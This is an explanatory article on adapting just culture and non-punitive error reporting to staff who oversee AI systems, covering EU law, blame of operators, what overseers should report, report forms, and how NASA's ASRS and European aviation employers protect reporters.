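# Just culture and non-punitive error reporting for people who oversee AI

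## What just culture is and why it has been proposed for AI oversight

Just culture is a way of handling mistakes at work in which an organisation does not punish people for honest errors that are in line with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The idea developed in aviation and spread to hospitals from about 2001. Since 2022, several writers on system safety, air traffic control and AI governance have proposed something like it for staff who oversee AI systems, whether by monitoring them or by checking, approving, overriding or stopping their outputs.

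In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a benefits office reviews an AI system's recommendations and approves one to stop a family's payments. An hour later, she realises that the system had attached a stranger's income to the family's record. The letter has not gone out and nobody else has noticed. She can cancel the decision and say nothing, or cancel it and tell her employer that she approved something wrong. The family is safe either way, so this is a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone caught it in time or by luck. But the fault that mixed up the two records may still affect other files, and if she keeps quiet, her employer loses its best chance of finding it.

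According to *Just Culture*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, people who report their own unintentional offences should be protected from punishment and prosecution if the offences would otherwise have stayed hidden. This is because an employer who punishes someone for coming forward mainly teaches their colleagues not to.

The psychologist James Reason set out that reasoning in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), where he treated just culture as one component of a wider safety culture. In his account, fair treatment comes first because it builds trust, and without trust people do not report incidents. When they do trust their employer, they report even incidents that only they know about, and the organisation learns from the reports where it is weak. The process can still fail when trust exists. A caseworker may give up on a clumsy form, or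 a manager may collect hundreds of reports and act on none.

### Definition and history

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, made just culture a legal term. Article 2(12) defines it as a culture in which front-line operators and others "are not punished for actions ..." that are "commensurate with their experience and training", while "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Because the standard depends on a person's training and experience, a novice and a veteran may be held to account differently for the same slip. The standard does not depend on how much harm followed. Article 1(2) adds that the sole objective of occurrence reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to attribute blame or liability.

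In a blame culture, the employer finds and punishes the person who made a mistake, and often leaves its cause in place. *From blame to learning*, a study of a just culture programme for head nurses, describes the effect in hospitals, where nurses fear punishment, lawsuits and the loss of their jobs or reputations. Many doubt that a report would improve anything, and some stay silent even when a patient is at risk. A no-blame culture exempts everybody, so the employer cannot hold someone accountable for knowingly approving the outputs of a broken system. Just culture keeps discipline but bases it on conduct rather than outcome. Hindsight bias makes this difficult. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* notes that people judge the same act more or less harshly depending on how badly things turned out.

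Healthcare writers usually sort conduct into three kinds, and Kumah (2025), in *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, pairs each with a response.

- An honest error is an unintended slip, lapse or mistaken judgement by someone trying to do the job properly. The caseworker made one if she opened the family's record, read it and overlooked the stranger's income, and the response is to redesign the system around her.
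- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose risk the person does not see or wrongly believes to be justified, often because the workplace rewards it. It fits a caseworker who stopped opening records because the system had been right for months and her daily target left no time, and the response is coaching.
- Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A caseworker who knew that the income data were corrupt and approved the whole batch anyway would fit, and she may face discipline.

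The regulation has no category for at-risk behaviour, so a strict employer could call the skipped records a wilful violation, since the caseworker skipped them on purpose. Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), in *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, stress that gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are terms from regulation, not from human factors, the study of how people perform at work. Organisations relate the two sets of terms using tests, such as asking whether a peer with the same training could have done the same thing.

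In the 1990s senior figures in aviation came to accept that they lost safety information when they punished individuals, and they began to design non-punitive reporting systems. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) traces the wider concept of safety culture to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. It reports that people in aviation at first saw little need for the concept because they trusted training, cockpit design and standard procedures. A runway collision at Milan Linate in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002 ended that confidence in Europe. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, then worked with two universities on a safety culture questionnaire. It has 48 questions on eight dimensions, one of which is just culture and reporting, and organisations in 33 European states have used it.

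In 2001, David Marx wrote a primer on just culture for health care executives, and hospitals adopted the terms "human error", "at-risk behaviour" and "recklessness", but practice has lagged behind. Kumah reports that critics still question whether just culture consistently produces fair treatment. The obstacles Kumah lists are an entrenched habit of blame, managers who treat similar incidents differently, staff who mistake the approach for leniency, and fear of litigation.

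*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), a preprint based on interviews with fifteen laboratory workers and five aviation workers, found the laboratory workers extremely reluctant to report incidents. Aviation's reputation for just culture is also open to dispute. The ICE Community relays findings, publicised by the US patient safety organisation ECRI, that rank aviation with the police and emergency medical services as the most punitive toward human error, and research laboratories and healthcare among the least. Even in healthcare, only 60% of workers believed that their organisation responds to error without punishment. Fifteen interviews are too few to overturn a ranking of whole industries, but if both findings hold, punishing little may not be enough to get people to report incidents.

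### The overseer and the blame

The EU AI Act gives the overseer a legal position where a system counts as high-risk, the class that carries the Act's heavier duties. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and usually employs the overseer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

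Requirements for training, authority and support matter more to a just culture than they might seem to. Under the aviation definition, an error is judged against the person's experience and training, so whoever controls the training also sets the standard. Authority matters because an approval means little if the person giving it has no real power to refuse. Support would presumably include enough time to open each record. If so, a deployer who sets an impossible daily target shares the fault when a reviewer approves a record without opening it.

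*Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (Franchina, 2023) lists the abilities that overseers should have under the draft of Article 14. They should understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use that output or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. The benefits caseworker is exposed to both errors, and more so the longer the system has been right. Awareness is a weak defence against such a habit, and after an incident an employer can point to the warning about bias and treat the overseer's trust in the machine as a personal failing.

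Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, while the system and its makers escape the worst of the blame. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies her work to the European plans for human oversight. Also citing Kak and Green, he warns that oversight can become a rubber stamp for harmful applications while front-line operators are held responsible for failures that began elsewhere. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that doctors could likewise be held legally liable for errors over which they have limited control.

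Dobbe's main example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian crossing the road. The test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage focused on her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the driver's role as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and no adequate way of dealing with their automation complacency. It attributed all of these failings to the company's safety culture. The board had taken a similar view of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, where the design of the automation let the driver disengage for long periods.

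None of this clears the Uber driver. In a just culture, investigators would still ask whether she consciously disregarded the risk, and she could still be disciplined, but they would also look beyond her conduct.

Blame can also damage the oversight itself. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* argues that professionals who worry about their accountability may avoid an AI tool or, when a case is unclear, simply agree with it. They may also be less candid afterwards, because a prosecutor could use an operator's admission that they doubted the AI's advice but followed it anyway. This is a forecast by specialists about tools that aviation does not yet use, and no one has measured the effect there. If the forecast is right, a punitive employer loses both the report and the independent judgement it hired the overseer to provide.

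*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from a survey of 109 clinical, managerial, legal and IT staff in one Romanian healthcare network. Only 24.8% were familiar with the EU's AI Act, compared with 67.9% for its data protection regulation. Staff who scored higher on a 20-item test of the liability rules felt more confident about disclosing and reporting an AI error (a correlation of 0.49, or 0.41 after adjustment for professional role). The survey used a convenience sample and measured everything at one time, so it cannot show that teaching people the rules would make them report errors. It also measured confidence rather than actual reporting. Still, the result fits the idea that uncertainty about who will be blamed keeps people from reporting errors.

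### Who has proposed it for AI

Dobbe makes the broadest case. He builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer who treats accidents as products of a whole system, including its managers and regulators. He takes seven lessons for AI from her book *Engineering a Safer World*, including that operator error results from the environment in which it occurs and that blame is the enemy of safety. He wants organisations that use AI to run reporting systems, and says the usual reasons staff ignore them are an unclear interface, a lack of follow-up, and fear that the information will be used against the reporter or someone else.

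Dobbe takes his remedy from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot whose advice is mostly about procedure. Dekker recommends that an organisation handle adverse events through a process that is separate from performance review, explains how it reaches its judgements and allows appeals. The organisation should decide who takes part, so that people who know the work have a voice, and who picks those people, so that the process doesn't look like management judging its own staff. Dobbe's support for this advice comes from aviation and healthcare, not from trials with AI operators. He acknowledges that Boeing produced the 737 MAX despite belonging to an industry known for its safety culture, and he calls it naive to think that system safety methods carry over to AI without difficulty.

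Franchina, a professor of transport law and former legal expert at EUROCONTROL, considers a case in which an air traffic controller ignores a correct suggestion from an AI tool and an incident follows. It is then unclear whether the controller was negligent, and whether the AI's suggestion now defines what a careful controller would have done. A controller who follows a wrong suggestion could also be accused of negligence. Since controllers cannot know in advance whether a suggestion is correct, both following and ignoring it carry a legal risk. Franchina concludes that it would be unfair to place all the responsibility on humans and their duty of oversight. He proposes a sliding scale of liability that would relax the traditional tests of intent and causation where AI acts autonomously or lacks transparency, and keep them where humans supervise it or where it is transparent.

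A person who supervises an opaque system falls under both halves of the scale, and Franchina does not say which half prevails. If supervision is the deciding factor, the traditional tests still apply to the very people he wants to relieve.

He would leave the principle of just culture as it is and count AI as a new player within it. Baumgartner and Malakis, both working air traffic controllers, argue in the same issue of EUROCONTROL's magazine that the definition itself may need to change. Their best argument is that controllers receive no formal instruction in machine learning or its limits, so almost any mistake they make with an AI tool is commensurate with their training and hard to blame on them. Responsibility then moves to the organisation that failed to train them. Article 26(2) strengthens this argument for AI overseers in general, because a deployer that gives them too little training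 would breach its own duty and weaken its case for disciplining them. But the argument also gives a deployer that wants to be able to punish overseers a reason to put them all through a short course on automation bias, whether or not the course changes how anyone works.

Other proposals are briefer and often aimed at different people. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggests confidential databases for AI professionals, modelled on aviation's voluntary reporting systems. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends a speak-up culture at AI developers and equates it with aviation's just culture. The two are only loosely equivalent, because a developer's employee who warns about a dangerous model is raising a concern about the company, whereas the caseworker is admitting to something she did herself. A rule against retaliation for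 raising concerns does not obviously protect her. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) is closer to her position. It calls on organisations that deploy AI to set up easy ways to report near misses and protected routes for escalation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a legal argument by Chatzipanagiotis that incident reporting under the AI Act would improve if lawmakers separated it from liability and created independent investigators, as aviation has done.

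Interest within aviation has grown too. EUROCONTROL devoted its September 2025 Just Culture Conference to automation and AI, according to its *Human Factors Newsletter* (2025). The conference brings judges and prosecutors together with aviation professionals. Participants noted that law changes slowly and that courts have little discretion in applying it.

### Where the comparison with pilots and clinicians strains

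The European Union regulation is written for identifiable professions. It lists who must report, including the pilot in command, the person who signs an aircraft's release to service and state-authorised air traffic staff. It also lets professional organisations of aviation staff take part in additional reporting systems. An AI overseer may be a claims handler, a recruiter or a content moderator on a temporary contract. Many have no licence, no professional body that could say what a competent colleague would have done, and no union to accompany them at a hearing. The employer then writes the standard, investigates the error and decides the penalty. Overseers without a licence need not fear a regulator revoking it, but the lack of one also makes their job easier to lose. Clinicians who oversee AI, by contrast, keep both the protections and the risks that come with their profession.

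Aviation also has investigators who work for neither the airline nor the regulator. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that public databases of AI incidents, which cover many industries at once, lack such investigators. An overseer who disputes the employer's account of what went wrong therefore has no equivalent of the NTSB, which found that Uber shared the fault in its case.

Volume is another difficulty. A hypothetical reviewer who approves 2,000 outputs a day with 99.9% accuracy would still make two errors a day, or more than 400 in a working year. Aviation's rules call for named individuals to report certain occurrences within 72 hours, which is workable when each occurrence is a distinct event that the person remembers. If the same rule applied to the reviewer, it would produce either many near-identical reports or, more likely, none. Reporting every error would also put hundreds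 of admitted mistakes on file under one person's name, and some managers would wrongly read them as evidence of carelessness.

Machine learning systems make it harder to judge what a peer would have done. Baumgartner and Malakis point out that these systems, unlike conventional automation, can change their behaviour as they take in new data. A colleague who looks at the same case three months later may be working with a system that no longer makes the mistake, or makes it in a different place.

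The hardest difference is that overseers may never find out that they erred. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway knows it within minutes, but a reviewer who wrongly approves the rejection of a loan or job application usually hears nothing, because the applicant goes elsewhere. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, a speaker warns that even staff who see something go wrong may attribute it to a completely different cause rather than to the AI. The benefits caseworker was unusual in noticing at all, and protecting reporters does not help with errors that nobody has noticed. Radiology offers a partial precedent, since its specialists also judge large numbers of cases and may miss things without knowing it. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* reports that many radiology departments introduced peer review and discrepancy conferences, where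 colleagues discuss missed findings to learn from them. An organisation that wants reports from its AI overseers would probably need a similar routine review of a sample of approved outputs, to find errors for overseers to discuss.

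## Choosing what overseers should report

Overseers who can report only the mistakes they know about will report very little, because they never find out about most of their wrong approvals. A useful list of reportable events therefore has to include doubts, overrides and the conditions in which people check. The AI Act offers little help with this because its reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which have their own legal test and exclude near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. An employer that wants to track them has to write its own list of reportable events.

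### The reportable events

Six kinds of event would cover most of what an overseer can usefully tell an employer. The examples are invented.

- A wrong output caught in time. A radiologist sees that an AI tool has marked a rib shadow as a tumour, and deletes the mark before signing the report.
- A wrong output approved and discovered later. The benefits caseworker approves a recommendation to stop a family's payments, then finds a stranger's income in the record.
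- A correct output wrongly overridden. A bank's fraud analyst releases a payment that the system had rightly blocked, because the customer sounded convincing on the phone.
- An alert ignored or switched off. A nurse mutes a sepsis alarm after a night of false warnings and misses a real one.
- An output that the overseer could not judge. A loan officer sees a score of 31 out of 100, with no reasons given, and has to accept or refuse the application.
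- Working conditions that made checking impossible. A content moderator has a quota of 2,000 items in a shift of seven and a half hours, which leaves 13.5 seconds for each.

A reporting scheme should cover wrong overrides as well as the machine errors that overseers let through. Employers may want to leave out wrong overrides because the machine was right and needs no repair. But if overseers report only the errors they let through, managers will see only evidence that they trust the system too much, and will keep telling them to trust it less. Franchina's air traffic controller, who runs a legal risk both by following the tool and by ignoring it, needs to be able to report both kinds of mistake.

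Muting an alarm is harder to admit because the nurse did it on purpose, but often for a reason the employer can fix. Sidhu and colleagues warn that monitoring systems become harder to tune as they grow, since a more sensitive system also sends people more alerts to check. Reports of muted alarms show which alerts staff have stopped believing.

When an overseer cannot judge an output, there may be no error. Many review screens offer only a button to approve and a button to reject, so a doubtful case looks like a confident decision in the records. A third button that passes the case to a colleague would record the doubt without asking anyone to admit fault. Some evidence suggests that such doubt is common. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety and risk. In the past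 year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure either whether errors had occurred or whether errors had reached patients; the article is inconsistent about which. The respondents were managers, so the survey is weak evidence of how often the clinicians at the screen are in doubt.

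The moderator's quota is a hazard, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines as a condition that can lead to an incident once the system is in use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls the result "fictional human oversight", meaning that a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical means to judge independently. The paper, a perspective piece, does not estimate how common this is, but it recommends a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions. If the moderator reports the figure of 13.5 seconds, the employer can check it against its own logs before anyone is harmed. Such a report is also a complaint about the employer, so the overseer may need a different kind of protection from that given for admitting a mistake.

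### Whether to report every catch

Catches will usually far outnumber the other events. Suppose an office's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 300 are wrong, and its overseers catch 240 of those and miss 60. If the overseers took ten minutes to write up each catch, they would spend 40 hours a month on reports, and the analysts would then have 240 reports to read.

There are good reasons to want overseers to report every AI error they catch, even those that seem trivial. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) notes that near misses often occur more frequently than harmful events, and that systematic tracking reveals patterns across events of varying severity. Economou directs AI evaluation and governance at the US hospital group Duke Health. At an event covered by Healthcare Innovation, she warned that an AI error, unlike a one-off human mistake,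 can repeat across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it. An overseer who dismisses an error as trivial cannot know whether thirty colleagues have dismissed the same one. Sidhu and colleagues cite a related argument that harms which look insignificant individually can be severe when added together.

The main argument against this is the burden on the people who write and receive the reports. For some tools, that burden would be absurd. Raj Ratwani runs a human factors research centre at MedStar Health, another US hospital group. He said at the same event that MedStar's evaluations of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from a consultation, found multiple errors in every patient encounter. A doctor who saw twenty patients a day would have to file at least forty reports. Analysts reading them all could easily overlook the few reports of wrong approvals, from which they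 would learn more about why checking fails.

The best compromise is probably to count every catch but write up only some of them. Review software can already log each override, and the overseer can add a reason from a short menu. At ten seconds each, the 240 catches would take 40 minutes a month. The reason is necessary because an override shows only that the overseer disagreed with the system, and she may have been wrong.

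A full report would make sense when an error is of a new kind, would have caused serious harm, or was caught by luck. Luck matters because an error noticed an hour after the normal check is evidence that the check failed. The office could also ask for full reports on a random one in twenty of the remaining catches, in case overseers misjudge which errors are trivial. This would add at most twelve reports a month. If the count for one kind of error jumped, for instance after a software update, the office could ask for more.

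Repeated errors also need a rule. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Within an organisation, analysts can keep one open case for each known fault and count each recurrence, so that they investigate the fault once and still see whether it is spreading. The same paper's monitoring guidelines allow organisations to merge and prioritise alerts, provided this never hides severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly, and the same limit would suit overseers' reports.

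Joyce and colleagues suggest an even lighter method, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that seem inaccurate or strange. This would give an early warning, but someone would still have to find out what each thumbs-down meant.

### The report form

The form has to help an analyst distinguish causes that look the same to the overseer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer service agent that normally bases its advice on a customer's order history. When a limit on database requests blocks access to that history, the agent gives generic advice. Anyone reading the answer would think the agent had reasoned badly, and only a record of the blocked request would show otherwise. The paper's framework, designed for AI systems that act autonomously, sorts causes into three groups: faults in how developers built the system, problems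 in its surroundings (such as missing information or a broken tool), and errors in how it understood or carried out the task.

Seven fields are enough for a first report. The middle column below shows what the benefits caseworker might enter, with invented details.

| Field | The caseworker's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Eligibility checker, version 4.2 | Shows whether the fault arrived with an update |
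| Input | Case reference; the income belongs to someone else with the same name | Separates bad data from bad reasoning on good data |
| Output | "Stop payments", 94% confidence | Records the error exactly, and how certain it looked |
| What the overseer saw | The recommendation and the total income; the source of the income was on another tab | Separates evidence she overlooked from evidence the screen did not show her |
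| Time available | About 45 seconds; daily target of 600 cases | Separates inattention from a workload that nobody could manage |
| What was done | Approved at 10:12, cancelled at 11:15, letter not sent | Shows whether harm is still possible and how the error came to light |
| What would have helped | A warning when the names match but the dates of birth do not | Points to a remedy that only someone doing the job might think of |

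The reporting software should fill in the AI system's name and version. Joyce and colleagues observe that frequent updates can change a tool's risks and that staff do not always know which AI tools are part of their workflow. A caseworker cannot be expected to remember a version number, and she may not know that the eligibility checker relies on a separate program to match records.

In the output field, the overseer should describe what happened and leave the explanation for later. A caseworker who writes that the AI misjudged the family's income has settled on a cause, and it is the wrong one, because the system reasoned correctly from another person's data. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has the same rule. It also lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which would suit an overseer who learns of a wrong approval months later.

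An employer should not adopt that template unchanged. It is meant for reports to an outside body and covers the model in detail, including its architecture, release date and known limitations. For initial and follow-up reports, it has no separate field for what a human reviewer saw or how long the reviewer had, but it includes a box for "user behaviour" among the suspected causes. An employer that relied on it would learn very little about the conditions of the check, which would make it easier to blame the overseer. The fields for what she saw and how much time she had also supply the facts for the substitution test, which compares her with a peer.

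The field for what she saw is the hardest to fill in honestly, because the stranger's income will seem obvious once she knows about it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI write a short justification in their own words at the time. The note would show what she was thinking before she knew the outcome. Writing it would also take some of her 45 seconds, so it only makes sense for decisions that allow more time.

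The form can use a case reference to point to the technical evidence in the logs instead of holding it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators on request. Using a reference also avoids copying the family's finances into a second database. Sidhu and colleagues warn that keeping enough data to trace an incident can conflict with collecting as little personal data as possible. The conflict is sharper here because the logs must be kept until the errors surface, which may take months.

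### Five reports from sixty misses

In the invented office, the overseers missed 60 wrong outputs in a month. Suppose that 15 of these come to light, through complaints, appeals or chance, and that the overseers report 5, or about 8% of all their misses. A manager who treated the reports as a full count would conclude that the overseers had caught 240 of 245 wrong outputs, or 98%, when they had caught 240 of 300, or 80%.

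Real overseers may catch far fewer than 80% of wrong outputs. Ratwani described simulation studies in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI-written drafts that contained an error, and 75% of the physicians missed it. If the office's overseers missed the same share, they would let through 225 of the 300 wrong outputs and might still file only five reports.

Some aviation reporting is far more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. But a bird strike is easier to notice than a wrong approval, because it often leaves a dent or a carcass that several people could see, while a wrong approval looks the same in the records as a right one.

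A change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. If overseers miss 60 errors, 15 of those surface, and they report 5, a later rise to 10 reports could mean that they are missing twice as many errors. It could also mean that they are missing the same 60 and reporting more of the 15 that surface, which would be good news. Estimating the number of unreported misses takes audits and planted test cases.

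The five reports are still worth having, because each can expose a cause. Once an analyst knows that the system merges people with the same name, they can search for similar merges and may find other errors among the 60. Automated monitoring might not have found the fault. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Failures of a technical service are easier to notice than a wrong judgement about a family's income, so the figure applies only loosely to overseers.

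The causes that come to light will also be a skewed sample. Families whose payments stop will complain, but those who are overpaid may not. The office could fix every fault named in its reports and still miss the one that causes most of its errors. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from several groups when knowledge of incidents is spread among them. They cite a study of an emergency department in which healthcare staff identified most incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also helped. For the benefits office, this would mean sending successful appeals and complaints to the analysts who read the overseers' reports.

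### What hospitals do now

Some hospitals have partly put this into practice. Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms. At the event, which Healthcare Innovation covered in March 2026, Economou said Duke was adding a flag to its existing patient safety reporting system so that staff could mark a safety event as involving AI. Problems that are not about safety go to a separate inbox. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports. They work with the people responsible for the tool to find the root cause, but reach their own conclusion. Joyce and colleagues report that some health systems require an AI expert or governance staff to review any safety report that may involve a clinical AI tool.

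MedStar has a similar reporting option, which Ratwani called "a weak solution", and is working towards regular tests of its AI tools. Software could help staff trace a problem to the AI by adding to every safety report a list of the AI tools that had been active in the patient's record. Healthcare Innovation's article gives no figures for how many events staff at either hospital have flagged, so it is unclear how many problems the flags identify.

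Hospitals can also send reports to outside organisations. The patient safety organisation ECRI has run a confidential reporting network for medical technology since 1972, and Pennic reports that in August 2026 it opened the network explicitly to errors and near misses involving AI. ECRI's engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report, follow up with the organisation that sent it, and issue a hazard alert if the problem could affect other hospitals.

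*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* includes voluntary, blinded reporting among its seven elements of responsible use. The guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (2025), which announced it on 17 September 2025. It advises hospitals to record AI-related near misses and harms in their existing incident systems and to share de-identified details through an independent body, such as a federally listed Patient Safety Organization.

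"Blinded" may suggest more protection than the guidance provides. The blinding conceals the patient and the hospital from outsiders, but the section on reporting has no rule on whether a hospital may discipline the staff member who filed the original report. Its examples of reportable problems are all faults in the tool: unsafe recommendations, a serious drop in performance after an update, and biased outputs. They do not include cases where a clinician wrongly overrode a correct recommendation or had no time to check one.

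The Joint Commission has since built a voluntary certification on the guidance, as Digital Health Insights reported in *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (June 2026). A month later Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health system to earn it. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the certification assesses organisations and does not validate individual AI products. Its standards cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and evaluation, and transparency and training. Staff reporting no longer has its own heading, though it may come under monitoring, so a clinician in a certified hospital would still have to ask what happens to her if she files a report.

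## Building a reporting channel that overseers can trust

Two aviation schemes have written rules on whether people who report their mistakes can be punished. In the United States, pilots can report to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the regulator waives the penalty if they meet certain conditions. In the European Union, the report usually goes to the employer, and a regulation limits what the employer may do with it. Employers of AI overseers can borrow from both, but the schemes work best for mistakes that would stay hidden if nobody reported them, whereas software records almost everything an overseer does.

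### How a report passes through NASA

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes reporting his own mistake. While flying in California, he flew through the corner of a Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a busy airport. The controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the message and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing happened as a result, but he reported it because the same overlap of radio calls could mislead another pilot, with worse consequences.

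His report went to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, founded the programme in April 1975. By August the FAA had agreed that NASA would run it, because it expected more reports if another agency kept the reporters' names. The FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can file a report, which then goes through these steps.

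1. The reporter fills in a form on paper or online. An identification strip on the form holds the details that show who is reporting.
2. NASA screens the report. Information about a crime goes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and information about an accident goes to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.
3. Analysts study the account and can contact the reporter if something is unclear. NASA uses retired controllers, mechanics, and both active and retired pilots for this work.
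4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. Unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, it keeps no copy.
5. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report. It sends urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes its findings. Accascina notes that the database and a bulletin called CALLBACK are open to every pilot.

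According to the circular, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. TinyFish's unsigned newsletter item *flight recorders without immunity* puts the number of reports at more than a million.

The FAA gives reporters two protections. It does not use a report, or information derived from one, in enforcement, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. It may still learn of the violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. In that case it can record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if all of these conditions hold:

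- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

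The returned strip is the proof. Because the FAA can still record a violation, a pilot who uses the waiver once may not qualify again for five years. The waiver binds only the FAA, and the circular does not restrict what an airline may do to a pilot whose mistake it discovers itself.

### How a report passes through a European employer

Under Regulation 376/2014, the European Union law that defines just culture, most reports go to the reporter's own employer. The staff it lists must report certain events that may pose a significant risk, such as near collisions, fuel problems and structural defects. The employer has up to 72 hours to send the details to the authorities. It must also run a voluntary system for other events, for suspected hazards, and for staff who have no duty to report. It may combine the mandatory and voluntary systems.

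The employer therefore holds both the report and the power to dismiss the person who wrote it. Much of the regulation is meant to keep these separate. Article 6 requires each organisation to designate one or more people to handle reports independently. Article 15 bars organisations and states from using the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. Article 16 allows other staff to see names and personal details only where an investigation makes it absolutely necessary, and it keeps personal details out of the national database.

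Article 16 also protects people from their employer and from the state. An employer may not subject staff to "any prejudice" because of what a reporter has told it. The rule covers the reporter and any colleagues the report mentions. It also covers contract staff, and it binds both the company that employs them and the one they work for. States must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they know about only from a report, though national criminal law takes precedence. If disciplinary or administrative proceedings go ahead for another reason, nobody may use the report against the reporter or the people it mentions. These protections have exceptions, including wilful misconduct.

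Each organisation must consult staff representatives and then write internal rules that explain how it guarantees these protections. Each member state must designate a body that enforces the protections and can ask to review the internal rules before they take effect. Staff who believe their employer has broken the rules can complain to this body or inform the European Commission, and the employer may not penalise them for doing so.

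The AI Act has no equivalent of these provisions. An employer that wants to offer them to overseers can write its own rules and consult staff about them, but it cannot create a public body to hear complaints. The nearest substitute might be an outside arbitrator whom staff help to choose and whose decisions the employer agrees in advance to accept. Without one, an overseer who thinks the employer has broken its promise can complain only to the employer.

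### Choosing who receives the reports

The caseworker who approved the wrong recommendation could tell her line manager, who is nearby and can act quickly. But the manager also sets the caseworker's target of 600 cases a day and writes her appraisal. If the caseworker reports that the target left her 45 seconds to check the file, she is criticising the person who will decide how to respond.

An outside body like NASA would probably earn more trust. Few overseers have access to one, although hospital staff in the United States can use ECRI's reporting network. An outside analyst would have more trouble inspecting the employer's software or searching for other files with the same fault. NASA has a similar limit, since it can warn the FAA about a hazard but cannot remove it.

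A separate safety team inside the organisation is the best compromise for most employers. It should not answer to the overseers' managers or to the department that bought the AI system, which has reasons to blame the user. NASA's choice of analysts suggests that the team should include people who have done the overseers' job. A former caseworker would know, for example, that caseworkers don't open the second tab when the queue is long. Small employers may not be able to spare anyone for the team. The European regulation lets small aviation organisations share the work with similar ones if the authority agrees. Three small councils could likewise share an analyst, who would also be more independent of each council.

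The team can still send de-identified copies to an outside body where one exists. ASRS accepts copies directly from organisations' internal systems, so a report can help both the employer and the rest of the industry.

None of this should delay the correction. If the letter stopping a family's payments is about to go out, the caseworker has to cancel it at once through the normal procedure. Her manager may well learn of the mistake that way, so her protection cannot depend on keeping it secret.

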